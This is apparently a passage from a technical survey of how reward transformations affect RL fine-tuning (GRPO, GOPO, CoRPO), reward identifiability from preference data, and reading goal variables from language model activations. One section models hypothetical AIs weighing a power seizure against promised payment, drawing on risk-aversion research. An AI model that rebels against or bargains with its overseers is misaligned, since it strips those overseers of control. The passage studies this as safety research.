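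Because the opponent changes as the model does, the model can also fail to settle on a style. Take three styles whose scores follow the earlier lotteries A, B and C, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A model that mostly uses B moves towards A, one that mostly uses A moves towards C, and one that mostly uses C moves towards B. All three styles average 5, so maximizing expected reward would not favour any of them. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that with rewards of this kind, where one reply's gain is another's loss and the group's total reward is constant, the updates are in general not the gradient of any objective.

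### How GOPO compares with GRPO

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using groups of eight replies. Most runs used the Skywork reward model, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. GPT-5 compared replies from models trained with GOPO and GRPO for the same number of steps.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate on summarization ranged from 52% to 61%, depending on the training step and the randomness of the sampling. On chat, it ranged from 46% to 59% and was below 50% in 5 of 24 comparisons. For the two smaller models, win rates at the end of training ranged from 49% to 58%.

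GOPO also learned faster. On summarization, the largest model trained with GOPO took 100 steps to match the validation reward that GRPO reached after 200. At that point, GPT-5 preferred the GOPO model's replies to those of the final GRPO model 52% of the time. GOPO ignores raw scores, yet it led on validation reward, which is an average of them. This suggests that part of its advantage comes from faster optimization.

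One reason could be that GOPO's advantages are larger. Their mean square is 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)), or about 1.71 for groups of eight, while GRPO's is always 1. Choi and colleagues show that this increases gradient noise by the same factor, and observe that GOPO moves away from the reference model faster. Adam would cancel most of a constant factor in gradient size, but larger advantages would still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. A fairer test would divide GOPO's advantages by 1.31, the square root of 1.71, or compare the models at equal KL divergence.

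### Other relative rewards

In *From Absolute to Relative*, Niu, He and colleagues (2026) turn ranks into rewards between 0 and 1 and use them in group-based training. If GRPO then standardizes these rewards, its advantages equal GOPO's divided by the same factor of 1.31, which removes the difference in size.

For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on writing tasks, using ranks instead of scores raised the result on a writing benchmark from 72.88 to 73.64 with one existing reward model and from 73.12 to 74.71 with another. Replacing the reward model with one that takes several replies together as input and ranks them directly raised the result to 81.33. Getting a better order therefore helped much more than discarding the gaps between scores.

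For math and logic problems, Niu and colleagues add a small rank bonus to the correctness reward. The bonus is always below 0.1, so it can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, but it lets the model learn from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 62.9% under GRPO to 65.9% on math, and from 54.3% to 64.8% on logic. The ranking also favored shorter correct answers, so these gains do not come from relative scoring alone.

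A program can also leave out scores altogether. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline in which a judge compares every pair of replies to a prompt and each reply's reward is its win rate.

### Rewarding the better of two wrong answers

A relative method can reward a wrong answer because others in its group are worse. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, found this when training models to judge which of two solutions was correct. A correct judgment earned 0.5 or 1, depending on how confident it was, and a wrong one earned −1 or −2. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so a wrong judgment with a reward of −1 had a positive advantage of 0.125. In one early batch, 18% of all responses were wrong but had positive advantages.

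GOPO has the same problem, because half of every group without ties gets a positive advantage even if every answer in it is wrong. Like other rules based only on rank, it can't reject all the options.

CoRPO, their alternative, subtracts the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher, from each reward. With a threshold of 0, the judgment above gets an advantage of −1. A designer who transforms the rewards must also transform the threshold, as with a satisficer.

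This repair doesn't always change what training does on average. If a model's group mean on some prompt is always below the threshold, CoRPO subtracts a constant, which doesn't affect the expected gradient. On average, training still shifts probability from answers worth −2 to answers worth −1, as maximizing expected reward requires. But each individual update now pushes down every wrong answer in the group, and so moves probability towards answers outside it.

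CoRPO scored about 1.5 points lower than GRPO on the kind of problem used in training, but higher on the other kind, by 1.5 points after training on coding and 0.2 points after training on math. Models trained on coding problems averaged 65.5% on coding with CoRPO and 67.1% with GRPO, and 61.7% on math with CoRPO and 60.2% with GRPO. Models trained on math averaged 61.5% on math with CoRPO and 63.0% with GRPO, and 47.2% on coding with CoRPO and 47.0% with GRPO.

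Ranking replies only against others with the same result also keeps correctness separate from quality. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for agents that write software, ranking failed attempts by their progress and successful ones by how cleanly they worked.

### When magnitudes are worth keeping

Ranks discard the size of a failure as well as correctness. Suppose one of eight replies would cause serious harm and scores −1,000, while the other seven score between 0 and 1. GRPO gives the harmful reply an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about 0.38, so nearly all of the update goes into avoiding the harm. GOPO gives the harmful reply −2 and the next-worst reply −1.43, even though the next-worst reply is acceptable. GRPO's sensitivity to extreme scores helps here, but it did damage in the case of the wildly overrated reply. Which method is better depends on whether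 extreme scores more often reflect real differences or reward model errors.

A designer who can estimate the size of these errors doesn't have to choose between raw scores and ranks. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives each reply a range of plausible rewards, calibrated on a small set of labeled examples. It then averages the differences between a reply's reward and those of the others in its group, giving less weight to a difference when either reply's range is wide. If every range shrinks to a point, the method becomes Dr. GRPO.

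In their example, three replies have estimated rewards of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first estimate has a wide range. The middle reply is slightly below the group's mean, so Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.007. Giving less weight to the uncertain comparison with the first reply changes this to +0.003, which has the same sign as the advantage under the true rewards. These weights depend on a reference width in the reward's units, so the method is not invariant even to a change of units unless that width is rescaled too.

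The gaps in quality between replies are also more useful when people report them directly. A reward model fitted only to choices has to infer the gaps from how often people prefer one reply to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) trained models on feedback about how much better one reply was, and found that people or judges rated the results higher than those from training on order alone.

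## What choices and latent-variable theorems reveal about a goal's scale

Every procedure so far started from known scores, but often someone has to infer an unknown objective from choices, as when a reward model learns from people's comparisons. Invariance limits what they can infer. If squaring a procedure's scores doesn't change its behavior, an observer who sees only that behavior cannot tell whether the scores were squared. The choices of a best-of-n sampler therefore reveal at most the order of its scores. The probabilities of a KL-regularized policy also reveal the gaps between scores, if the observer knows β and the reference distribution.

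### When data are good enough for a use

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Even unlimited data from a given source may fit many reward functions equally well. A use of the reward function, such as finding the best policy, may also give the same result for many reward functions. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R produces and h(R) the result of the use. The data suffice for the use when, for all R₁ and R₂,

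f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies h(R₁) = h(R₂).

Suppose the data are error-free comparisons between the four options in the running example. The scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and the scores 0, 1, 4, 9 both fit these data. Argmax picks d either way, because every list of scores that fits the comparisons ranks d highest. The data even exclude some lists that would also make argmax pick d, such as 0, 2, 1, 3. But the comparisons don't settle the choice between c and an even lottery over a and d, because c has the higher expected score under 0, 1, 2, 3 and the lottery has the higher expected score under 0, 1, 4, 9.

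The comparisons are the same for both lists, so anything computed from them is also the same, and better processing cannot help. A second source of data can help if it distinguishes reward functions that the first cannot.

### Error-free comparisons

Skalse and colleagues study agents that earn a reward at every step. The *return* of a sequence of steps is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every earlier step in the sequence. A *trajectory* is an unending sequence of steps, and a *fragment* is a finite one. A fragment may be a single step or empty, and an empty fragment has a return of 0.

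Suppose a judge compares fragments by their returns without error. Comparing single steps reveals the order of their rewards, and comparing each step with the empty fragment reveals whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. Any transformation of the step rewards that preserves all the judge's answers must therefore be strictly increasing and map zero to zero. Skalse and colleagues call this a *zero-preserving monotonic transformation*. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number always preserves the answers, because it multiplies every return by that number too.

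Whether other transformations also fit the judge's answers depends on the environment. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent can repeatedly choose between two actions with rewards 1 and 1.9. Taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which ties with taking the second action once. To preserve this tie, a transformation must keep the second reward at 1.9 times the first, so only positive scaling remains. By contrast, if only the first step can earn a reward, longer fragments add no information, and every zero-preserving monotonic transformation fits the judge's answers.

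If actions have deterministic results, error-free comparisons are enough to find the best policy, because the agent can aim for the top-ranked trajectory. If results are random, comparisons may not be enough. The judge compares c with a and c with d, but never c with a lottery between a and d, so the judge's answers cannot determine whether the agent should choose c or the lottery.

### Choices between lotteries

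If a judge compares lotteries over trajectories by expected return, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that the judge's choices determine the returns up to a positive affine map.

Choices determine the rewards of individual steps less closely than they determine returns. *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state. Over a trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every return changes by the same constant. For example, suppose γ is 0.5 and a task gives a reward of 0 on its first step and 2 on its second, for a return of 1. Setting Φ to 2 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere changes the rewards to 1 and 0, and the return is still 1.

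Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are best, so this ambiguity is usually harmless. Data from an agent's policy can leave a more serious ambiguity. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the agent's policy depends only on the average of the two rewards, so rewards of 0 and 2 fit its behavior as well as 2 and 0 do. If the probabilities later change to 90% and 10%, the first pair averages 0.2 and the second 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, whatever averages one chooses for the actions whose probabilities have changed, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behavior.

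### Why errors can be informative

People who compare two things make more mistakes when the two are close in value. Adding a temperature T, which measures how noisy the choices are, to the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of choosing x over y as

P = σ((G(x) − G(y))/T),

where σ is again the sigmoid and G is the return. Solving for the gap gives

G(x) − G(y) = T · log(P/(1 − P)).

In the running example, a person choosing at temperature 1 picks d over c 73.1% of the time with the original scores and 99.3% of the time with the squared scores. A judge who never errs picks d every time in both cases, so noisy comparisons can reveal more about the scale of the scores than perfect ones.

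Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined with unlimited data of each kind:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling of step rewards, at most all zero-preserving monotonic maps |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | Positive affine maps of returns |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories, known T | A constant added to all returns |
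| Noisy comparisons of fragments, known T | Nothing, for steps that can occur |

The last row follows from comparing each step with the empty fragment, which turns the formula for a gap into a formula for the reward itself. If T is unknown, the scale is undetermined too, because doubling both T and every return leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues give some transformations that don't change the comparisons, but they do not determine the complete set.

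In practice, the gaps are harder to measure when a judge makes fewer errors. At a temperature of 0.05, a judge would choose c over d about once in 500 million comparisons.

### How the result depends on the noise

The formula for the gap assumes that the noise has a particular shape. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) show in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between an annotator's errors on two replies has a logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives a different model. Suppose people choose one reply over its rival 75% of the time and another over its rival 99% of the time. The second gap is 4.2 times the first with logistic noise and 3.4 times with normal noise.

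Both are *Fechnerian* models, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in utility. *Time will tell* (2018) traces them to a 1958 result by the economist Gérard Debreu. Within this class, some information about utility gaps doesn't depend on the exact shape of the noise. If people choose b over a as often as they choose c over b and d over c, the three gaps must be equal, which rules out the squared scores.

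But this conclusion fails if some pairs are harder to compare than others. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) discusses generalized models in which the probability depends on both the utility gap and the difficulty of the choice. Suppose two options have original scores s and t, and the temperature for that pair is s + t. Since s² − t² = (s − t)(s + t), dividing the gap between the squared scores by this temperature gives the original gap, s − t. The squared scores then predict the same choice frequencies for every pair as the original scores do at temperature 1, so we couldn't tell which account is right from any number of comparisons between these options.

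Adding noise to utility differences can also distort estimates of risk attitudes. At temperature 1, an agent with the original scores chooses the even lottery between a and d instead of c 37.8% of the time. An agent with utility 1 − e⁻ˢ is more risk-averse, but the model predicts that it chooses the lottery 40.4% of the time, because its utilities are closer together. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that the problems of Fechnerian models persist even if analysts estimate the noise without assuming its shape and let it vary across people and sets of options.

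*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* adds a practical objection. Almost everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are nearly equal, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so a reward model has to infer frequencies from similar pairs.

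The researchers instead showed five people more than 25,000 pairs of replies and asked how much they would pay for the better reply in each pair. This took about 6–10% longer per pair than asking only which was better. A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. Some of that difference may be due to units, because choices contain no information about the scale of the payments. The method assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every level of spending.

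### Does a reward model only need the right order?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only *order consistency* and does not have to recover the gaps between true rewards. An order-consistent model gives the higher score to whichever of two replies has the higher true reward, even if the replies answer different prompts. Ties aside, its scores are a strictly increasing function of the true rewards. Sun and colleagues say that order consistency is enough for optimization by sampling and for contextual bandits, in which an agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward.

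By the earlier proofs, best-of-n and quantilizers with a single score per reply depend only on the order of the scores. The same is true of a bandit that knows the expected reward of every action and can choose freely in each situation. It is not true of a bandit that averages transformed rewards, because transforming rewards before averaging them can change which action has the highest average. KL-regularized training and GRPO can also produce different policies from two reward models that rank replies identically.

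Even without noise or a penalty, the order of replies may not be enough to identify the best model if no available model can give the best reply to every prompt. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, one model avoids a serious medical error, a gain worth 100, while another answers two other prompts slightly better, a gain worth 0.2 on each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is far worse overall. The paper proves that no algorithm can always find the best available model from ordinal comparisons of replies to the same prompt. In one training run on such comparisons, the average loss fell, but 27 of the 100 held-out examples the researchers tracked had a higher loss than at the start.

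Comparing replies to different prompts would help put all prompts on one ordinal scale. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons for another reason: the replies tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In their example with normally distributed scores, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, or 84.3% if the variance of the scores is ten times as large. But even perfect comparisons across prompts would not show whether one large improvement is worth two small ones.

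Order consistency also does not establish whether a reply is good enough to accept. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model on additional labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to give its scores the absolute meaning that Bradley–Terry scores lack. These labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes. Such benchmarks mainly test ranking, so they would probably not measure most of the benefit of a meaningful threshold.

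The order of replies is easier to learn than the size of the gaps between them because it requires weaker assumptions about noise. Sun and colleagues assume only that annotators are right at least half the time, and more often when the difference between replies is larger. The reply chosen more often is then the better one, whatever the exact shape of the noise.

But choices alone cannot reveal even the order of a person's preferences without assumptions about the distribution of the noise in their valuations, as Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) note in *Time Will Tell*. A person whose valuations vary may usually choose the option with the lower average value, just as GOPO can favor a style with the lower average score. The paper shows that response times can replace such assumptions under a condition that many standard models satisfy. Response times help because people usually decide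 faster when the difference in value is larger.

### Recovering hidden variables

Another way to learn about a goal, without relying on choices, is to look for a hidden variable that represents it. *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (nonlinear ICA) assumes that observed data x come from independent hidden variables s₁, …, sₙ through an unknown smooth, invertible function f, so that x = f(s). *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) explains that a model is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data uniquely determines its parameters. Often the distribution leaves some ambiguity in the parameters, such as their scale.

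Independence alone is too weak to identify the hidden variables. For any two observed variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁, so x₁ could be one of the hidden variables. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) solve this problem with an additional observed variable u, such as the time or a class label. The hidden variables must be independent of one another given u, and u must affect their distributions in sufficiently varied ways.

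Their method trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. With unlimited data and a smooth, invertible network, each output of the network's feature layer is an invertible function of one hidden variable.

These assumptions cannot determine that function. Let φ be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. If we replace s₁ with φ(s₁) and change f so that it first undoes φ, the observed data stay the same. The hidden variables also remain independent given u, because φ acts on only one of them.

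*Causal representation learning* allows the hidden variables to influence one another. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) identify these variables using data from *perfect interventions*, which cut a variable off from its causes and give it a new distribution. For any number of variables, two suitably different interventions on each are enough to recover the causal graph and each variable up to a smooth invertible function of itself. With two variables, one intervention on each is enough when combined with data collected without interventions, under an extra condition that excludes coincidental matches between the distributions.

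More interventions of this kind cannot reveal the scale, because for every intervention on the original variables, an equally targeted intervention on the transformed variables produces the same observations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the exact outcome of an intervention on such variables cannot be predicted. The strength of a causal influence can still be measured as the KL divergence between the distributions with and without it, because the transformation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

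### The sign problem

If a hidden variable ranges over an interval, a continuous invertible function of it must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. A function that rose and then fell would take some value twice, so it would not be invertible. This argument requires a continuous variable, because if the variable took only four values, all 24 reorderings of them would be invertible.

These theorems therefore recover the order of a one-dimensional goal variable only up to reversal. If the four options are points on a continuous scale, their recovered values could be 0, 1, 4 and 9, or 0, −1, −4 and −9. Argmax picks d with the first list and a, the worst option, with the second. Invariance to increasing maps doesn't prevent this, because reversal is a decreasing map.

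One trusted comparison from outside the theorem is enough to determine the direction. If we know that d is better than a, we know whether the function increases between them, and a monotone function that increases between two points increases everywhere. If each comparison is right 80% of the time, the majority of five independent comparisons gives the correct direction 94% of the time. Hyvärinen and colleagues could use the true variables to correct the signs in their simulations, but someone studying an unknown goal doesn't have those variables.

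Sometimes the recovered variable isn't even a monotone function of the true one. If u changes only how widely a variable spreads around zero, the method may recover the variable's absolute value but not its sign, so Hyvärinen and colleagues compared absolute values in one simulation. For a goal variable centered on zero, losing the sign would make the best and worst options look the same.

### Assumptions that would fix the spacing

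Several additional assumptions would reduce the remaining ambiguity to an affine map:

- The hidden variables combine linearly. Linear ICA recovers non-Gaussian variables up to order, scale and sign. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also list results in causal representation learning that assume linear causal relations, linear mixing or both.
- The mixing function and the distributions of the hidden variables meet further conditions. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives conditions under which only a linear transformation of each variable remains.
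- The distribution of the variable is known. If it is uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the value of an option is its quantile, or 1 minus its quantile if the direction is wrong.
- The variable determines choices between lotteries by its expected value, or noisy choices through differences with the same noise for every pair. A rich enough set of choices then reveals which gaps are equal.

An assumed distribution is hard to check against the recovered variable, because a suitable increasing map can give any continuous variable any continuous distribution. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' main experiment, the causal relations were linear and Gaussian, and the recovered variables correlated almost perfectly with the true ones. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee such a close linear match, so the Gaussian form probably helped fix the spacing of the variables' values.

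Linear results usually leave the sign undetermined too. For example, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) defines success as recovering the variables up to order, scaling and sign flips. Once the spacing is known, two options with different known scores determine the remaining direction, unit and zero point, which a fixed threshold or a KL penalty with a given β may require.

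## Goal variables read from a model's internals

A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. Some of them may encode a *goal variable*, an internal quantity that represents how good the model judges an option to be. Anyone who recovers such a variable has to deal with the following argument:

1. The recovered variable matches the model's own only up to a strictly increasing transformation.
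2. The model applies some decision procedure to its own variable.
3. We apply a procedure to the recovered variable, to predict the model or to train another one.
4. Our result is therefore the same under every possible transformation only if our procedure is invariant.

The conclusion is about all problems taken together. On a particular problem, the order of the options may be enough to determine the answer, even for a procedure that isn't invariant. Maximizing expected value isn't invariant, but in the running example dominance still determines 40 of the 45 comparisons among options and 50-50 lotteries.

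### What a probe's scale reflects

The identifiability theorems in the previous section leave the scale open because they assume little about how the variable is stored. Researchers usually look for the variable with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations trained to predict a label. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete. They used many such choices to fit a utility for each task, then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the activations at the end of the task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

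A linear probe can preserve the spacing of the model's internal values even if its training labels are distorted. Suppose a model stores the scores of the running example in one activation h, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and we train a probe on the labels 0, 1, 4 and 9. The best linear fit is 3h − 1, which gives the equally spaced values −1, 2, 5 and 8. But models have thousands of activations. If another one happens to contain h², the probe can use it to match the squared labels exactly, and the probe's output then has the spacing of the labels.

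High correlations do not rule this out. The correlation between 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 4, 9 is 0.96, which is higher than either correlation Gilg and colleagues found.

The training loss also affects the scale of a probe's outputs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe by logistic regression on the difference between the activations for a preferred reply and a rejected one. The labels record only which reply was preferred, so the spacing between outputs depends on the shape of the logistic loss. If the probe classifies every training pair correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss. Without a penalty on large weights, the size of its outputs then depends on when training stops.

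The weights of the model's later layers determine how much a change in the variable changes the output, so they contain information about its scale that doesn't depend on any label. Researchers can measure this effect by *steering*, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. However, the direction that best predicts a property may not be the one that later layers respond to. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probe directions steered only weakly. Their cosine similarity with the difference between average activations, which steered well, was between 0.25 and 0.46 (1 is parallel and 0 is perpendicular).

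### The procedure is unknown too

Let u be the model's variable and D its procedure, so that D(u) is its choice. For any one-to-one function g, define a second procedure by D′(v) = D(g⁻¹∘v), which first undoes g and then does what D does. Then

D′(g∘u) = D(u).

A model with variable u and procedure D therefore behaves like a model with variable g(u) and procedure D′, in new situations as well as familiar ones. For example, one model might store 0, 1, 2 and 3 for outcomes a, b, c and d, and average these numbers over the outcomes of a lottery. Another might store 0, 1, 4 and 9 and average their square roots. Both assign 1.5 to the even lottery over a and d, so they choose c, to which they assign 2. g may also be decreasing, since minimizing −u is the same as maximizing u.

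We can resolve the ambiguity by assuming either the procedure or the numbers. Economists assume that the agent maximizes expected value, and its choices between lotteries then determine u up to a positive affine map. An interpretability researcher could instead take the stored numbers as they are and infer the procedure from behavior. Making both assumptions can lead to mistakes. If we take the second model's stored numbers and assume that it averages them, we value the lottery at 4.5 and c at 4, and wrongly predict that the model will choose the lottery.

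Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimate a model's utility function and decision procedure together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They warn that if we assume a model maximizes perfectly, we may mistake its reasoning errors for preferences. For example, selfish-looking behavior may come from a failure to plan ahead. Their utility function covers the model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their decision procedure has parameters for discounting, short-sighted planning, imprecision, repetition of earlier actions and random lapses.

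They fitted this to language models playing three games about shared resources, under 24 assigned personas. Estimating both the utility function and the procedure predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a fit from one game had some predictive value in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests from behavioral economics did not consistently predict how the models played. A utility function without its procedure may therefore be a poor guide to choices in a new setting, even if it was measured carefully.

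### When relabeling matters

Relabeling a variable never changes what the model does, and it doesn't have to harm our predictions. Suppose we record how often a model picks x over y for many pairs, and fit a flexible function H(v(x), v(y)) to these frequencies, where v is the recovered variable. If we square v and fit again, H changes to compensate, and the predictions for new pairs stay the same. But we have to use the same transformation when fitting and when predicting. Tanaka and colleagues' predictor of algorithm performance failed because it was trained on scores with one spacing and tested on scores with another.

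The compensation stops working when we take the variable somewhere that H doesn't cover, such as a gamble or a new optimizer.

### Predicting a choice between sure outcomes

If a model picks the best of several sure outcomes, the order of its goal variable's values is enough to predict its choice, provided we know whether higher values mean stronger preference. Steering can show whether they do. Gilg and colleagues added their probe's direction to the activations on the text of one task and subtracted it from those on the text of the other. As the steering strength went from −6% to +6% of the typical activation size, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The methods they tried on Qwen produced no comparable swing, so the probe predicts that model's choices, but there is no evidence that it controls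 them.

Recovering a preference order from a model also requires that the model have a single consistent one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Linear probes on the activations of larger models predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted separately to each outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Both tests count how often the utilities identify the chosen option, so they are evidence about the order of the utilities but not their scale.

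Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute even that a single ordering underlies a model's choices. If one did, with the same kind of noise for every item, a model that prefers A to B and B to C should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C. They tested this condition on seven open models, using jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Violations exceeded chance in nearly every combination of model and topic, and persisted when the wording and the order of the options were held constant. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

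The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 70% of the time violates the condition without any cycle. Mazeika and colleagues let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, so a single order can produce these frequencies if C is much noisier than A and B. A single order still cannot produce the cycle in the car dilemma. Chawla and colleagues often get better predictions from a mixture of several orders. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orders was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B but 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, so whether a single goal variable exists may depend on the model and the subject.

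The order of tasks by probe score can also change with the persona a model plays. Under Gemma's default persona, a probe on its activations scored benign tasks 4.52 higher than harmful ones. When Gilg and colleagues told the model to play an evil persona, harmful tasks scored 1.15 higher than benign ones.

A model may not act on the preferences it states when asked. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a similar gap between fitted utilities and behavior. Neither gap is due to the scale of the utilities, so recovering their exact spacing would not close it.

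### Predicting a gamble

Suppose two AIs both want more resources, and each would have a 50% chance of success if it tried to seize power. A method that recovers only how an AI ranks outcomes returns the same variable for both. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an article from the research nonprofit Forethought, shows how differently they could behave.

The first AI's utility is linear in resources. To keep it from rebelling, we would have to pay it more than half of what it could seize, even if it trusted us completely. The second has *constant absolute risk aversion* (CARA), with utility

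u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is its wealth in dollars and α is 0.01. This function rises steeply at first and never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of everything is worth at most 0.5 to this AI.

Suppose that each AI believes there is a 51% chance that we will keep our promise to pay x dollars, and that a failed rebellion and a broken promise both leave it with nothing. The CARA AI cooperates if

0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

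or x > 100 · ln 51. An offer of $394 is enough. The linear AI requires 0.51x to exceed half of what it could seize, so it demands about 98% of the total.

If rebellion were more likely to succeed than we were to pay, order alone would be enough to predict what the AIs do. Rebellion would offer a higher chance of reaching any level of wealth above zero, so it would dominate, and both AIs would rebel. If we are more likely to pay than rebellion is to succeed, the prediction depends on scale. Payment being more likely is also Forethought's condition for a deal with a risk-averse AI to be possible.

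The spacing doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the necessary payment rises to about $3.9 million, which might still be affordable. But an AI with this α is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,001, so someone who tested it only with gambles of that size could hardly tell it from the linear AI. An AI can also be too risk-averse. With an α above about 0.07, it would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of the $394 payment.

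A wrong assumption about the procedure can lead to equally serious errors. Forethought mentions *rank-dependent utility*, in which an agent gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Suppose a third AI has linear utility but treats a 50% chance of a gain as if it were 38%. It values a 50% chance of $100 at $38, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calculates the same value for the CARA AI. But to give up a 50% chance of seizing power, the third AI would need a guaranteed payment of 38% of everything it could seize, while the CARA AI would accept $70.

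### Weighing two goals

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between goods from fitted utilities. They fitted a curve of the form a · ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, then found quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such a rate matches quantities of two goods that have equal utility, and applying the same increasing map to all the utilities leaves equal utilities equal. The rate requires the model to have compared the two goods, directly or through other outcomes. The logarithmic curves, which fill in the quantities between those tested, depend on the spacing between utilities as well as their order.

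The rates depend on how the question is worded, however. In an informal replication, GPT-4o's answers implied a rate of 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life under the original wording, but only 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. The order was the same under both wordings, with Nigerian lives valued above Japanese lives and Japanese lives above American ones.

If we recover two goals separately, each comes with its own unknown monotone transformation. Suppose one probe measures how much a model values a user's safety and another how much it values the user's savings. Adding their outputs means little, because even changing the units of one can reverse the ranking of the sums. The model's choices between options that differ in both safety and savings could put the two goals on a common scale. If the values of the goals add, and the model is indifferent between a certain gain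 in safety and a certain gain in savings, then the two gains have equal value. Enough such indifferences would determine the spacing between levels of both goals in a shared unit.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, with money as the shared unit. They described a person's preferences to a language model and asked it how much the person would pay for each of several flights, apartments or hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

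Suppose the model estimates that a traveler would pay $500 for one flight and $400 for another. If both flights cost the same, the price of the better one could then rise by $100 before the traveler became indifferent. If the model's estimate of that increase were $60, it would still rank the flights correctly, but no single dollar utility could produce all three answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies in all six models they tested, mainly between the two types of question, and averaging repeated answers did not remove them. The experiment shows that a model can rank options sensibly without giving consistent amounts. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, however, so a model's own goal variable might be more consistent.

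### Selecting and training with a recovered variable

Someone might use a goal variable found in one model to score another model's replies. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the replies to each prompt, so an unknown increasing transformation of the variable doesn't change which reply is selected. In KL-regularized training, such a transformation can change the resulting policy. Replacing the values with their quantiles first prevents this, but it also discards any real differences in how much the choice of reply matters.

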